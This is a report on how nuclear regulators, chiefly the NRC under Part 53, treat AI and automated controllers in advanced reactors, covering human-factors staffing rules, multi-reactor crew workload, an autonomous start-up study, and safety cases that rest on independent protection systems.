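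Regulators have also begun to set out what they expect of AI. Han and Kim compare the NRC's automation scale with its five provisional levels of AI use, which run from no AI to full autonomy. At the second-highest AI level, the machine makes decisions and operates equipment under human oversight. At the highest, it does not depend on people, whereas operators at the top of the automation scale still monitor and provide backup where feasible. The NRC says that higher levels of AI autonomy may call for closer scrutiny. In joint guidance, the US, UK and Canadian regulators ask developers to consider which roles the AI will take, what new roles it creates for people, and whether people can intervene.

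### The US rule for advanced reactors

Part 53, the US licensing rule for advanced reactors, is optional and took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The rule defines automation as any device or system that performs all or part of a function or task, according to *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. An AI controller therefore counts as automation.

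eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* sets out what every applicant for an operating license must provide. The design has to reflect state-of-the-art human factors principles. Displays must show whether safety systems are bypassed and directly indicate the state of important equipment, such as whether a relief valve is open. The misleading light at Three Mile Island would not have met this requirement. Applicants also have to explain how they assign safety functions to people, automation or passive features. Operators must be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from wherever they work.

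Other requirements depend on whether the plant needs people to limit the consequences of an accident:

| | Plants that need human action | Self-reliant plants |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Individually licensed | Covered by a general license |
| Staffing plan | Must show, with human factors analysis, that the crew can maintain safety functions | Must provide continuous monitoring and someone responsible at all times |

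For the first class, NRC guidance lets applicants propose their own minimum number of operators. For self-reliant plants, eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* grants the license to anyone whose job may involve the controls and who follows its restrictions. Under eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, a plant qualifies as self-reliant only if it depends on safety features that credible human errors cannot disable. These errors include wrong actions as well as failures to act, so a plant whose crew could shut off essential cooling by mistake would not qualify.

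Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, a reactor in normal operation may automatically adjust its output to grid demand if a protection system, an automatic controller or an operator can immediately refuse unsafe demands. In an emergency, if protecting the public requires an action that departs from the plant's license, a senior operator or, at a self-reliant plant, a generally licensed operator must approve it first. An autonomous system could recommend such an action but not authorize it, so its interface would need a way to request approval quickly.

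According to the NRC's review guidance, applicants for self-reliant plants might not submit human factors analyses to support their staffing. An autonomous emergency system at such a plant could receive less human factors scrutiny than the same system elsewhere, leaving less evidence about how the crew would cope with accidents the designers have not analyzed. The NRC is also working on a simpler licensing rule, Part 57, for low-consequence reactors built in large numbers. *DOE NE Regulatory Framework Modernization* (Grabaskas, 2026) lists a draft of the rule as released in April.

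### One crew for several reactors

Some designs have one crew, or even one operator, run several small reactors. The NRC warns of "unit neglect", in which an operator concentrates on one reactor and ignores the rest, and "change blindness", a failure to notice important changes in the others. Both terms come from studies of people controlling several uncrewed aircraft. The problem gets worse when the reactors are in different states, such as when one is starting up and another is shut down for maintenance. Refineries bring in extra staff at busy times, but a remote plant may have nobody to call. The NRC advises its reviewers to ask applicants to justify their approach, for example with simulations.

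If each reactor needs an operator's full attention 5% of the time, independently of the others, then two or more reactors will need it simultaneously about 1.4% of the time at a four-reactor site and about 12% of the time at a twelve-reactor site. But a loss of grid power would affect every reactor at the site at once.

Automation could reduce this load. Hee-Jae Lee and Jonghyun Kim, in *Autonomous Power-Increase Operation for a Small Modular Reactor*, built a system that raised a simulated reactor from zero to full power in under eight hours. It used fixed rules for steps with clear conditions, such as starting the turbine. A learned controller spent almost five hours diluting the boron in the coolant, a task that normally requires an operator's judgment. When the researchers made one of its input signals stick periodically, the learned controller slowed down but followed much the same course,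 whereas a simple rule-based controller went off course.

The work covered one reactor on one simulator, without operators, so it doesn't show how many reactors a person could supervise. The researchers describe it as a basis for future workload studies, which should include faults as well as normal start-ups. An operator watching several start-ups may have little to do until problems occur in two of them at once.

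### Where the safety claim rests

An applicant can avoid having to prove that an AI controller is reliable by showing that conventional safety systems would keep the plant safe if it failed. Bye proposes this approach, along with limiting the controller's inputs and outputs so that engineers can test it for its intended use. Bye notes that nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million, which would be very hard to demonstrate for a learned system.

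Suppose an accident happens once in 100 years, the AI handles 1% of accidents wrongly, and the crew fails to correct 9% of those errors. Harm then occurs with a frequency of

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.000009 per year

or about once in 110,000 years. If an independent protection system prevents the harm in all but one case in 1,000, the frequency is 0.0000001 per year, or once in 10 million years, even without counting on the crew. The second claim is also easier to support, because engineers can test fixed logic more thoroughly than they can test people.

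This argument works best for a small controller with one job, such as the one in Bye's example, which adjusts the level in a tank. The Chosun group's safety controller had 94 outputs, so it would be much harder to confine. Bye also asks whether engineers can find every hidden link between systems. If the AI and the protection system shared a sensor, for example, one fault could defeat both.

Conventional protection also doesn't cover everything an autonomous emergency system does. In the tube rupture example, the reactor has already tripped when the AI chooses the wrong steam generator, and the trip does nothing to stop radioactive steam from escaping. What the interface has to prove therefore depends on the function:

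| Function | What safety can rest on | What tests of the interface must show |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor trip and injection | Conventional protection | Crews don't stop it by mistake |
| Cooling within limits | A fixed limiter that overrides the AI | Crews notice when the limiter acts and know what to do next |
| Choosing which generator to isolate | The crew, unless designers add an independent check | Crews reject a wrong diagnosis in time |

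The last row is the most demanding. To show with 95% confidence that crews fail less than 1% of the time, designers would need about 300 independent trials without a failure, far more than a normal validation program could run. They therefore have a strong reason to add an independent check, such as one that prevents a generator from being isolated if the water balance shows no leak in it and a leak in another.
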